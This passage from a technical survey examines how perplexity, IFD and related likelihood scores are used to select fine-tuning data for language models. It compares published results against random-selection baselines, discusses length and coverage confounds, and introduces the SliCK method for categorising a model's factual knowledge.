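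These gains come from the whole procedure, including the random draw. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) replaced random sampling with perplexity-based selection in a method that selects for coverage of the dataset. The change brought no noticeable gain and sometimes lowered scores when the subset was small.

### Low perplexity across whole datasets

Comparisons of entire datasets provide broader evidence for choosing low-perplexity data. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters each, using ten datasets that covered general instructions, code, maths and older language-processing tasks. For the main comparison, they drew 1,000 examples at random from each dataset. They report results mainly for ten of the base models, on 12 benchmarks.

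For many models and benchmarks, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model produced larger gains. Perplexity predicted these gains better than the average length of the examples or the similarity in topic between training data and benchmark. Harada and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works best on data from a domain or style that the model has already mastered.

Each of these correlations is based on only ten datasets, which differ in much more than perplexity. Training on Alpaca and UltraChat, whose responses were written by language models, improved scores on most benchmarks, while training on the three FLAN datasets, built from older question-answering and reading tests, lowered scores on most of them. Low perplexity may therefore partly reflect fluent, complete responses in the style of a language model.

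A pattern across datasets also may not hold within one. For example, code might be more predictable than chat and help more on average, but the model might learn the most from the least predictable programs in a coding dataset. The study supports choosing a familiar kind of text, but it is weaker evidence for dropping surprising examples from a dataset. Its benchmarks measure accuracy and answer quality, but not confidence.

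### GRAPE: choosing among responses

Perplexity filters usually choose among instructions, each with a fixed response. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, keep the instructions fixed and choose among responses. Their method, GRAPE, has three steps:

1. Collect several responses to each instruction, either from existing datasets that share instructions or by sampling from several models.
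2. Compute the probability that the base model gives to each response after its instruction.
3. Keep the most probable response (or several of them) for each instruction, and train the base model on the result in the usual way.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions about famous people and 1,000 about obscure people, with three answers to each. A filter that keeps the lowest-perplexity half of the questions will probably drop most of the ones about obscure people. GRAPE keeps all 2,000 questions and discards two answers to each, so the model still trains on questions about obscure people.

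GRAPE can still change which facts the model is trained on. If one answer about an obscure chemist gives dates and places and another is vague, the vague one will often be more probable. If the base model has learned a common error, an answer that repeats it may be the most probable.

Zhang and colleagues first tested GRAPE on about 80,800 problems in maths, coding and logic. They sampled extra responses from six larger models and removed those with wrong answers. Averaged over coding and maths benchmarks, GRAPE beat training on the original responses by 3.6 to 11.6 points for four base models. It also beat training only on responses from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the pool, by 2.7 to 13.8 points.

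(The gain of 11.6, for Qwen2.5-7B, is probably too high. On one benchmark, the paper gives its comparison model exactly the same two scores as a much weaker one, which looks like a copying error. Without that benchmark, the gain is 7.4 points.)

The second test is more informative because it has a random baseline. Zhang and colleagues combined the public training data of two model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, which gave them 350,400 instructions with at least two responses each. This time they did no further filtering for correctness. The figures are averages over general, knowledge, maths and coding benchmarks.

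| Response used for each instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable (GRAPE) | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Least probable | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| All responses (1.03 million) | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |

(The paper labels the third row "Highest", apparently for highest perplexity.)

The order is the same for all three models, which is good evidence that probable responses help when the questions stay fixed. Compared with the least probable responses, GRAPE raised scores by 9 to 11 points on MATH but by only 0.1 to 3.1 points on MMLU, which tests knowledge. In an experiment on another dataset, GRAPE beat random selection on TruthfulQA by only 1.2 to 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure calibration.

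Zhang and colleagues write the score as the probability of the whole response, without dividing by length. Anyone who copies this formula literally will favour short responses, because every extra token lowers the score. For example, a response of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each would score higher than one of 100 tokens with 0.85 each, although the longer response has the lower perplexity (1.18, against 1.25 for the shorter one).

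Because GRAPE favors probable responses, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could learn well from its own. They tuned a base model, had it generate solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. The copies scored 4 to 7 points below models trained on the original responses. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of variety in the generated solutions, so GRAPE seems to need a varied pool of responses from other sources.

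### Surprising tokens and forgetting

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, got good results from self-generated responses. They started with instruction-tuned models, sampled many responses per problem and kept only those they could verify. They also measured forgetting, the loss of ability on tasks outside the training data. The table shows how Llama 3 8B Instruct's results changed after they tuned it on MBPP, a set of Python problems.

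| Training responses | Mean perplexity | Change on MBPP | Mean change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.83 | −2.2% | −34.7% |
| The model's own | 1.16 | +1.6% | +3.1% |
| Original, with surprising tokens masked | – | +3.2% | −0.2% |

For the last row, Wu and colleagues kept the original responses but excluded every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4) from the loss. This excluded roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tokens and prevented almost all of the forgetting, so high-perplexity tokens seem to be its main cause.

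Wu and colleagues think predictable text does less harm because it changes the model's weights less. Zhang and colleagues measured this for GRAPE and found that its data did change the weights less, but the difference was under 0.5% of the total change.

It is less clear that masking works for facts. In the earlier example, "It is Canberra.", the rule would mask "It" (probability 0.25) and "Canberra" (0.1), so the model would learn only from "is" and the full stop. The surprising token "Canberra" is the information the example was meant to teach. Masking might therefore prevent some forgetting but also keep the model from learning new facts. Wu and colleagues trained only on programming and maths, where this problem matters less.

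### Self-aligned perplexity

Perplexity also depends heavily on style. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, give an example from PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. Under Mistral 7B, deliberately repetitive responses had a perplexity of 4.55, compared with 6.28 for GPT-4's direct answers. The repetitive responses had lower perplexity, even though Mistral would rarely write that way, because repetition is easy to predict once it has begun.

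Ren and colleagues propose a broader definition of how familiar a response is to a model. Let *s* measure how similar two responses are in meaning, and let *y* be a response drawn from the model. The familiarity of a candidate response *ŷ* is the average similarity:

$$F(\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\,s(y,\hat{y})\,]$$

If *s* counted only identical texts as similar, *F* would equal the candidate's probability. Plain perplexity therefore misses cases where the model would express the same content in other words, such as "It's Paris" instead of "Paris".

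Computing *F* would require many samples, so Ren and colleagues use an approximation called self-aligned perplexity. The target model first answers a small set of questions. To score a candidate response to a question, they put the model's answer to a *different* question in the prompt, instruct the model to follow that answer's style, and compute the candidate's perplexity. The example shows the model's style without revealing the answer to the question being scored.

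They used the score to choose between strategies for generating training data, each a combination of a teacher model and a prompt. On GSM8K with Mistral 7B, training on step-by-step responses gave 62.7% accuracy and training on direct answers by Claude gave 59.2%. Choosing the strategy with the lower plain perplexity would have selected Claude's answers (1.96 against 2.09), while choosing by self-aligned perplexity would have selected the step-by-step responses (2.26 against 2.45).

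Across all tasks, choosing a strategy with 50 scored questions gave an average accuracy of 64.19%, 0.66 points above the best single strategy. The score ranked the strategies only moderately well. On tasks where more training data helped noticeably, its mean rank correlation with the true order was 0.42.

Self-aligned perplexity adjusts for style but not for knowledge. If the target model hasn't learned a fact, a response that includes it will still contain an improbable token, even when the rest matches the model's style.

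### Superfiltering: GPT-2 as the scoring model

So far the scoring model has mostly been the target model or one of similar size. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues tested a much smaller one. They used IFD scores from GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to select data for LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. GPT-2 needs no training for this, and the cut-off and ranking stay the same.

They first compared GPT-2's rankings with those of LLaMA2-7B. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The last two columns show how much of the subset selected by IFD was the same for both models.

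| Dataset | Correlation, perplexity | Correlation, IFD | Shared, top 5% | Shared, top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.73 | 0.68 | 28% | 49% |
| Alpaca-GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 24% | 51% |
| WizardLM | 0.76 | 0.80 | 42% | 61% |

GPT-2 gave much higher perplexities than LLaMA2-7B, but the two models' IFD scores covered a similar range. Li and colleagues describe the rankings as highly consistent. On Alpaca, the two models' top 5% would share only about 730 of 2,600 examples (28%), though this is well above the 5% expected by chance.

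On all three datasets, GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, agreed with LLaMA2-7B more closely than the slightly larger GPT-2-XL did, so size was not the only factor. Differences in training data may explain GPT-Neo's closer agreement.

To measure performance, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on subsets of Alpaca and had GPT-4 compare each model with one trained on the full dataset. The score is 1 when wins equal losses, and 1.2 when wins exceed losses by 20% of all comparisons.

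| Selection method | 5% of Alpaca | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Perplexity, from GPT-2 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| IFD, from GPT-2 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| IFD, from LLaMA2-7B | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.29 |

Training on data selected with GPT-2's IFD scores gave better results than training on the full dataset, and scoring took 8 minutes instead of 161. Selecting with the target model's own scores gave better results still at every size, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting models in direct comparisons. Li and colleagues attribute this to the selected data matching the model better. When people compared the model trained on 5% of the data with the full-data model on 100 instructions, the 5% model won 50, tied 18 and lost 32, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.06). On Alpaca-GPT-4 the result was nearly even, with 49 wins and 46 losses.

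Selecting examples by GPT-2's perplexity (presumably the highest) gave very poor results. But in Su and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on the highest-perplexity tenth of an Alpaca sample beat one trained on the full sample on AlpacaEval. The base models, the judges' tests and probably the scoring models differed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the contrasting results.

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why small and large models agree. Both are trained on similar text, so both approximate the same patterns of language, even if the large model captures more detail. Both also give high scores to the same kinds of task. GPT-2, like the large model, ranks requests for stories near the top of Alpaca and sentence edits near the bottom.

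The second reason may account for much of the correlation. Even a model with little knowledge can assign a higher probability to a rewritten sentence than to a new story. If most of the agreement comes from such differences between tasks, the overall correlation could be high even if the models often ranked pairs of factual answers differently. Correlations within each type of task would show whether this is the case, but Li and colleagues report only one figure per dataset.

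### Evidence from preference data

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar agreement in preference data, where each instruction has a preferred and a rejected response. They trained four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, a common preference-training method. For 300 held-out examples, they recorded the training step after which the model reliably separated the two responses. The models learned the examples in much the same order across 40 runs, even though the models and training subsets varied.

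Larger models could use more of the harder examples. Gao and colleagues sorted the data from easy to hard and estimated the point where further examples stopped helping. This was 64% of the data for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. A ranking from the 3-billion model also helped a 7-billion model, but slightly less than the 7-billion model's own ranking did.

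The order of difficulty was thus fairly similar across the models, but the point at which examples became too hard differed. These models were much closer in size than GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B, which differ by a factor of more than 50. An example is "easy" here if a model soon learns which response people prefer, whether or not it has already learned the facts in that response.

### Agreement in ranking and knowledge of facts

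Two models can rank examples identically by perplexity even if they have learned different facts. Suppose a dataset has three questions, about the capital of France, the winner of the 2018 men's football World Cup and the mayor of a small village in 1950. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text before the 2018 tournament, so GPT-2 can't have learned who won, but a more recent large model could have. Both models could still assign the lowest perplexity to the answer about the capital and the highest to the answer about the mayor.

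The probabilities below are invented. The four other tokens have a probability of 0.5 each under GPT-2 and 0.6 each under the large model.

| Answer | Its probability, GPT-2 | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Its probability, large model | Perplexity, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.6 | 1.93 | 0.95 | 1.52 |
| World Cup winner | 0.05 | 3.17 | 0.9 | 1.54 |
| Village mayor | 0.001 | 6.93 | 0.002 | 5.22 |

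Both models put the examples in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But the large model has learned two of the answers and GPT-2 only one. For the large model, the World Cup example is almost as predictable as the one about the capital of France. A developer who used GPT-2's perplexities to separate familiar from unfamiliar examples could easily put the World Cup example in the wrong group.

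IFD scores from GPT-2 have the same weakness. The question makes "France" far more probable for the large model, which has learned the result, than for GPT-2, which hasn't. The example therefore gets a higher IFD score from GPT-2, and Superfiltering is more likely to select it as difficult even though it teaches the target model no new fact. Such a short answer would rarely reach the top 5%, but the same error can affect each fact in a longer response. To control how many unfamiliar facts the target model trains on, a developer needs at least that model's own probabilities, and even those depend on wording as well as knowledge.

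## Whether selected subsets beat random ones

Papers that propose a selection score often compare the selected subset only with the full dataset. Han and Huang, for example, found that a judge model preferred models trained on the top 10% by IFD to models trained on the full dataset, for two base models and two datasets. Their main tables don't include a random 10%, so they don't show whether a random subset would have done as well. In the original IFD experiments, the high-IFD subset of Alpaca did beat a random one. Later studies repeated the comparison with more datasets and several random draws, and the scores often did no better than random selection.

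### Two studies from October 2024

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) trained LLaMA-7B on subsets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples from four datasets: Dolly (15,000 examples written by people), Alpaca (52,000), part of FLAN (88,000) and Evol (196,000 written by ChatGPT). They compared IFD and three other selection methods with random draws. Of the four methods, only DEITA, which combines a learned quality score with a check for near-duplicates, consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval.

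On Dolly, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Diddee and Ippolito conclude that a result at one subset size may not hold at another, but some of the reversal is probably noise. Any two sets of 10,000 from a pool of 15,000 share at least 5,000 examples, so models trained on them should differ little. Each win rate came from only 300 instructions, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±6 points.

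One of their controls is kinder to the scores. They drew a "strict random" subset from the examples that no method had put in its top 10,000, and models trained on these did worse than the others in most tests. As a group, then, the methods do seem to find useful examples, but an ordinary random draw already contains a fair number of them. It also costs nothing. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that selecting from Alpaca by IFD took $111 of rented computing, compared with $16 to train on all of it. (Scoring with GPT-2 would be much cheaper.)

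In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) used two larger pools, OpenHermes 2.5 (over a million examples from 16 sources) and about 440,000 English ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. They selected 10,000 examples with each of six methods and compared the results with five random draws. The figures below are averages over tests of reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. "Cross-entropy" means choosing the examples with the highest total loss.

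| Pool and base model | IFD | Cross-entropy | Random, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 48.7 | 47.6 | 51.6–54.0 |
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 55.1 | 54.0 | 57.0–59.3 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 53.1 | 54.1 | 52.8–54.4 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 57.4 | 60.4 | 58.5–59.6 |

IFD did worse than the worst random draw in three of the four settings. Cross-entropy did so in two, but beat all five draws in another. Xia and colleagues report that no method was significantly better than random selection. However, their test seems to pool scores from benchmarks whose typical scores differ widely, so it could easily have missed a modest gain. The spread among the random draws is more informative. It was 2.4 points for Llama 3 8B on OpenHermes, so a method that beats a single random subset by a point or two may only have been compared with an unlucky draw.

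### Selecting from millions of examples

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison and colleagues tested the scores on a pool of 5.8 million examples and on a random sample of 200,000 from it. They trained Llama 2 7B and averaged its results on seven benchmarks. The random rows are means of three runs, and the other rows are from single runs.

| Selection | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million |
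|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |

Every likelihood score did worse than random selection at every size, and gave worse results when it had more data to choose from. The best method, RDS+, averaged 50.9 in the last column. It selects examples by how closely their internal representations resemble those of sample questions from the target tasks, not by likelihood.

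The IFD average combines very different results across benchmarks. With 326,000 examples, IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, against 33.9 for plain random selection, but only 17.0 on SQuAD, against 81.5. SQuAD asks for short answers from a passage and scores them by word overlap, so a correct answer inside a long sentence loses most of its marks. The model may have become wordy without reading any worse. Wordiness may also have helped on AlpacaEval, since this version didn't correct for length. It is a less obvious explanation for the fall on MMLU, from 52.2 to 45.7. Without SQuAD, the IFD average is 38.9, slightly above plain random selection (38.3) and below balanced random selection (40.8).

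Shu and colleagues found a smaller gap with a 16-billion-parameter model and a pool of 2 million examples. Selecting from the middle of the perplexity range scored 81.87 with 70,000 examples and 82.49 with 100,000, averaged over four benchmarks and five runs. Random selection scored 82.58 and 82.55, respectively.

Ivison and colleagues suggest that the scores favour particular sources. In a mixed pool, selecting by score can mean choosing between datasets more than between good and bad examples. They report that perplexity over-selected from ShareGPT (conversations with ChatGPT) and IFD from FLAN (older language-processing tasks). The reverse pairing would fit their results better, because IFD did well on AlpacaEval, where training on ChatGPT's style raises a model's score.

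### Length

Perplexity also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because later tokens have more context and are usually easier to predict. *LMD3* (2024) therefore compares perplexity only among texts within a limited range of lengths. A filter that keeps high-perplexity examples will tend to keep short responses, even if the model knows their content well.

Selecting by probability can also favour solutions with longer reasoning steps. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, sampled 20 solutions to each of 800 maths problems and kept the five most probable per token. The selected solutions had longer steps. The first token of a step is hard to predict because the reasoning could go in several directions, and a longer step has more easy tokens to raise the average.

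For example, suppose the first token of a step has a log-probability of −6 and each later token has −0.5. A step of 8 tokens then averages −1.19 (a perplexity of 3.3) and a step of 60 tokens averages −0.59 (1.8), even though the tokens after the first are equally probable in both steps. When Wang and colleagues corrected for the share of first tokens, the data they selected gave better results than data selected by an existing method based on the probability of each step.

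Other scores have different length biases. The cross-entropy score that Xia and colleagues used sums the loss over all tokens instead of averaging it, so it favours long responses. IFD selected short instructions from OpenHermes, with a mean of 42 tokens. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the high perplexity of short texts, but a simpler explanation is that short instructions usually contain less information that helps predict the response.

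These biases matter because length can have a large effect on the trained model. Xia and colleagues grouped OpenHermes into clusters and selected examples by token length within each. Llama 3 8B then averaged 56.2, above all five random draws, while Qwen2-7B averaged 58.2, within the random range. Shu and colleagues' length-based subset of 70,000 examples scored more than 8 points below a random one. A likelihood score can therefore do better or worse than random selection because of the lengths of the examples it selects.

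### Coverage

A random subset contains every kind of example in roughly its original proportion, while the top of a ranking may contain only a few kinds. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger tested whether this explains why random selection does well. They trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 1% to 75% of three multiple-choice datasets on social reasoning, common sense and reading comprehension.

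They ranked examples by five measures of difficulty: perplexity, low confidence in the right answer over the course of training, variability of that confidence, variance of gradients (VoG), and pointwise V-usable information (PVI). They didn't test IFD, but PVI is closely related. It compares the answer's log-probability with and without the question, using a separately fine-tuned model for each. Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best. Variability did best on the social reasoning data and VoG on the other two datasets, for both models.

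To measure coverage, Pandia and colleagues represented each example by the untuned model's final-layer activations at the last token and grouped the examples into *k* clusters. Let *P*(*j*) be the share of the full dataset in cluster *j*, and *Q*(*j*) the share of the selected subset. They compared the two distributions by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k} P(j)\log\frac{P(j)}{M(j)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Q(j)\log\frac{Q(j)}{M(j)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

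The divergence is 0 if the subset has the same mix as the full dataset, and it rises as the two mixes become more different. Suppose a dataset is half factual questions and half requests for stories. A subset with 90% story requests has a divergence of about 0.10 (with natural logarithms), while one with 52% has a divergence of about 0.0002. Pandia and colleagues averaged the divergence over several values of *k* and ten random seeds, because the clusters depend on both.

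Random subsets had the lowest divergence in every case. Across selection methods and subset sizes, higher divergence correlated with lower accuracy. Spearman's rank correlations for Llama 3 8B were −0.71 on CommonsenseQA, −0.81 on Social IQa and −0.87 on CosmosQA. For OLMo 2 7B they were −0.83, −0.90 and −0.88.

These correlations probably overstate the effect of coverage, because they combine subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the data can't differ much from the whole, and it also gives the model more to learn from, so size alone would produce a negative correlation. Pandia and colleagues leave the question of cause open.

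They also tried selecting for coverage directly, by taking one random example from each of many clusters. On the multiple-choice datasets, this worked about as well as random selection. They then tested it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, which mixes many kinds of task. The table shows OLMo 2 7B's results after training on a quarter of those examples. BBH tests reasoning and HumanEval tests coding.

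| Training data | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 examples | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| Selected for coverage | 62.6 | 48.4 | 40.2 |
| Random | 61.7 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 61.7 | 48.3 | 31.4 |

Selecting for coverage has a small advantage over random selection, and with 5% of the data random selection did better on HumanEval (36.5 against 31.8). The evidence is stronger that a very small high-perplexity subset can fail badly. With 1% of the data, the high-perplexity subset scored 11.5 on BBH, while a random subset scored 47.4.

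Xia and colleagues' results also fit the coverage explanation. When they took the highest-scoring examples within each cluster of OpenHermes instead of from the entire pool, Llama 3 8B's average rose from 47.6 to 52.5 with cross-entropy selection and from 48.7 to 51.1 with IFD selection. Both were still below the random mean of 53.0, and Qwen2-7B did slightly worse with IFD selection within clusters than from the entire pool.

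### Where a score did beat random selection

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest results in favour of IFD in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*. They selected 10,000 examples from each of three pools and averaged the results of five training runs. CoT is a set of 100,000 step-by-step reasoning examples.

| Model and pool | All data | Random | IFD | IFD from GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
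| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca-GPT-4 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 48.9 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, WizardLM | 49.6 | 48.0 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, CoT | 40.2 | 38.7 | 44.3 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca-GPT-4 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WizardLM | 63.3 | 64.7 | 64.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoT | 59.4 | 60.1 | 61.8 | 61.2 |

IFD beat random selection in five of the six settings, and the version scored by GPT-2 did so in all six. For Qwen2.5-7B, random subsets also beat the full dataset every time, so a win over the full dataset would have been little evidence that the score helped.

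These pools were smaller than those of Ivison and colleagues, and each came from a single collection, which left less room for selection by score to favour one source over another. That can't be the full explanation, because Diddee and Ippolito also selected from single collections and got inconsistent results. Li, Wang and colleagues started from models that were already instruction-tuned, so some selected subsets may have beaten random ones because they damaged the models less. With Llama 3 8B and the CoT pool, the IFD subset scored 9.6 points higher than the random one on knowledge tests and 9.8 higher on coding, but 2.5 points lower on reasoning.

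GRAPE, which chooses among responses, also beat random selection consistently, perhaps because it keeps every instruction and so can't narrow the range of questions. IFD most reliably beats random selection on tests where a judge picks the better answer, and the length and style of the responses it selects can help there.

### Controls for a study of calibration

All of these comparisons measure accuracy or answer quality, but the same problems apply to confidence. Suppose a developer trains one model on all 52,002 Alpaca examples and another on the top 5% by IFD, and the second is less overconfident. With three epochs and 128 examples per update, the first model gets about 1,219 updates and the second about 61. The second may be less overconfident only because it changed less from the base model, which was probably better calibrated.

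Training on a random 5% with the same settings and number of updates would rule this out. Several random draws would be better than one, because they varied so much in Xia and colleagues' experiments. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) provide a useful example in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, although they studied methods that select data for a particular task. They used three random draws at each of five budgets and also tested the untuned model. Random subsets often matched or beat popular methods, especially at larger budgets, and in some settings even the best methods did no better than the untuned model.

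A random subset of equal size still differs from the selected one in length and task mix. Length is a particular problem for calibration because confidence is often measured as the inverse of perplexity. If training on long responses makes a model write longer answers, its average token probability may rise even though it is no more likely to be right. A subset with more stories and fewer short factual answers could also change how the model replies to factual questions, regardless of which facts the subset contains. To find out whether familiarity itself affects calibration, researchers would need to compare familiar and unfamiliar examples of the same length and type, with the same number of updates.

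## What a likelihood score reveals about a model's knowledge

Researchers need a way to tell familiar examples from unfamiliar ones before they can compare them. A high loss can suggest that an example is unfamiliar, because a model should predict a statement of a fact more easily if it has learned the fact. But a response can also have a high loss for reasons other than missing knowledge.

### Why a response can surprise a model

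The response may contain facts that the model hasn't learned, or its style or format may be unfamiliar. The instruction may also allow many acceptable answers, of which the dataset contains only one. Finally, the response may be wrong.

Style alone can change perplexity considerably. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared the perplexity of several short texts under a 13-billion-parameter model. A repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexity, while richer vocabulary and subordinate clauses raised it. Formatting can also raise it. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) removed some of a model's internal features and measured the perplexity of its outputs with GPT-2 Large. Average perplexity rose by 24% on one task and 36% on another, though about 98% of the outputs were still valid. The paper attributes the increase to untidy formatting,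 such as stray dashes.

When a request has several acceptable answers, a model can have a high loss on one even if it knows them all. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses the example of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. If a model knows ten such animals and gives each a probability of 0.1, the loss is log 10, or 2.303, whichever one the dataset contains. "Canberra" had the same probability and loss in the earlier example about Australia, but there the model was unsure of the capital. In general, each of *N* equally probable answers has a loss of log *N*.

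An ambiguous question has a similar effect. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of asking what it's called when you mix up the letters of a word, where both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are valid answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) points out that requests for stories are the extreme case, because one prompt has many equally valid and very different responses.

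Even when there is only one right answer, a model can spread its probability over several correct phrasings (*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) makes this point). The surprise from wording adds to the surprise from content. Let *m* be the content of a response and *p*(*m* | *x*) the total probability of all responses with that content. If each response has only one content, then

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(m \mid x) - \log p(y \mid m, x)$$

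The first term on the right is the surprise from content, and the second is the surprise from wording. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.8 to all responses that mean "Canberra", and the wording in the dataset accounts for 5% of that. The response then has a probability of 0.04. If another model gives "Canberra" a total probability of only 0.05, but the wording in the dataset accounts for 80% of that, the response again has a probability of 0.04. Its perplexity is therefore the same under both models, even though the first has learned the answer and the second probably hasn't.

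The content term is also ambiguous. If a response in the dataset gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the right answer will assign "Sydney" a low probability. A high loss can therefore mean either that the model hasn't learned a fact or that it has and the dataset is wrong.

*Why Don't You Know?* measured how much this matters in practice. For the study, 539 questions with a single right answer were written, along with matching versions that accept any of several, such as a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. Five instruction-tuned models answered them, and the study measured how well the perplexity of each answer separated wrong answers from right ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance, perplexity scored 0.556 on the single-answer questions and 0.372 on the multiple-answer ones, although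 the models' accuracy was similar. The 15 other uncertainty measures in the study also did worse on the multiple-answer questions, on average.

These were the models' own answers. The problem may be worse for responses in a dataset, because a model tends to generate one of its most probable answers, while a dataset can contain any acceptable answer.

### The IFD score on three invented examples

The IFD score removes some of this ambiguity. Unusual wording raises the loss both with and without the instruction, so dividing one by the other partly cancels it. But the division doesn't cancel the effect of missing facts or of many acceptable answers. Take two biographies and a short story, with invented losses:

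| Response | Loss with instruction | Loss without | IFD, losses | IFD, perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography with unfamiliar facts | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Biography with familiar facts | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Short story | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The instruction for each biography gives the person's name. If the model has learned about that person, the name makes the birthplace, dates and career much easier to predict, and the loss falls by 1.0. If it hasn't, the name helps it predict little beyond the kind of text to expect. A request for a story also helps little, because the writer was free to invent the plot. Both formulas rank the unfamiliar biography and the story close together near the top, so a developer who selects by IFD will tend to choose both.

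Looking at the two losses separately wouldn't help either. The pairs are almost the same (1.8 and 2.0 against 1.7 and 1.9), even though one response would teach the model new facts about a real person and the other contains no new facts.

Li and colleagues suggest that tasks with high IFD scores train a model to draw on knowledge it already has. That may be true of many explanations and essays, but the formula can't distinguish them from responses that contain facts new to the model. The argument for dividing the losses depends on the model having learned most of the relevant knowledge in pretraining. Where it hasn't, the score counts missing knowledge as difficulty in following the instruction.

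A familiar biography can also score high because, if it begins with the person's name, the model can predict much of the rest without the instruction, as it can with the description of the coronavirus in Alpaca. A low score doesn't show that the model knows any facts, since sentence edits score low too.

### SliCK: testing knowledge with questions

Asking a model questions tests its knowledge more directly than a likelihood score does. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduced SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which classifies a fact by how often the model answers a question about it correctly.

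Each prompt contains four solved examples of the same type, so that a base model replies in the right format, followed by the question. Gekhman and colleagues used ten such prompts per question, with different examples chosen at random. For each prompt they collected one "greedy" answer, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5). This gave 170 answers per question, which they sorted into four categories:

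| Category | Greedy answers | Random answers | Example question and answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
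| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The shares are for Google's PaLM 2-S model and a set of questions generated from the database Wikidata.

To check the categories, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on five training sets and tested it on new questions. When they stopped training at the best point, the tuned models answered at least 95% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly but at most 1.8% of the Unknown ones, so the categories predict quite well what a model can answer after tuning. Using fewer than ten prompts made the Unknown category less reliable.

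Some questions in the Unknown category may be faulty. For example, the question about Benedict doesn't specify which of the several American towns with that name it refers to. Gekhman and colleagues also scored answers by exact match, so "Minnesota" would probably count as wrong even though the expected answer, Hubbard County, is in Minnesota.

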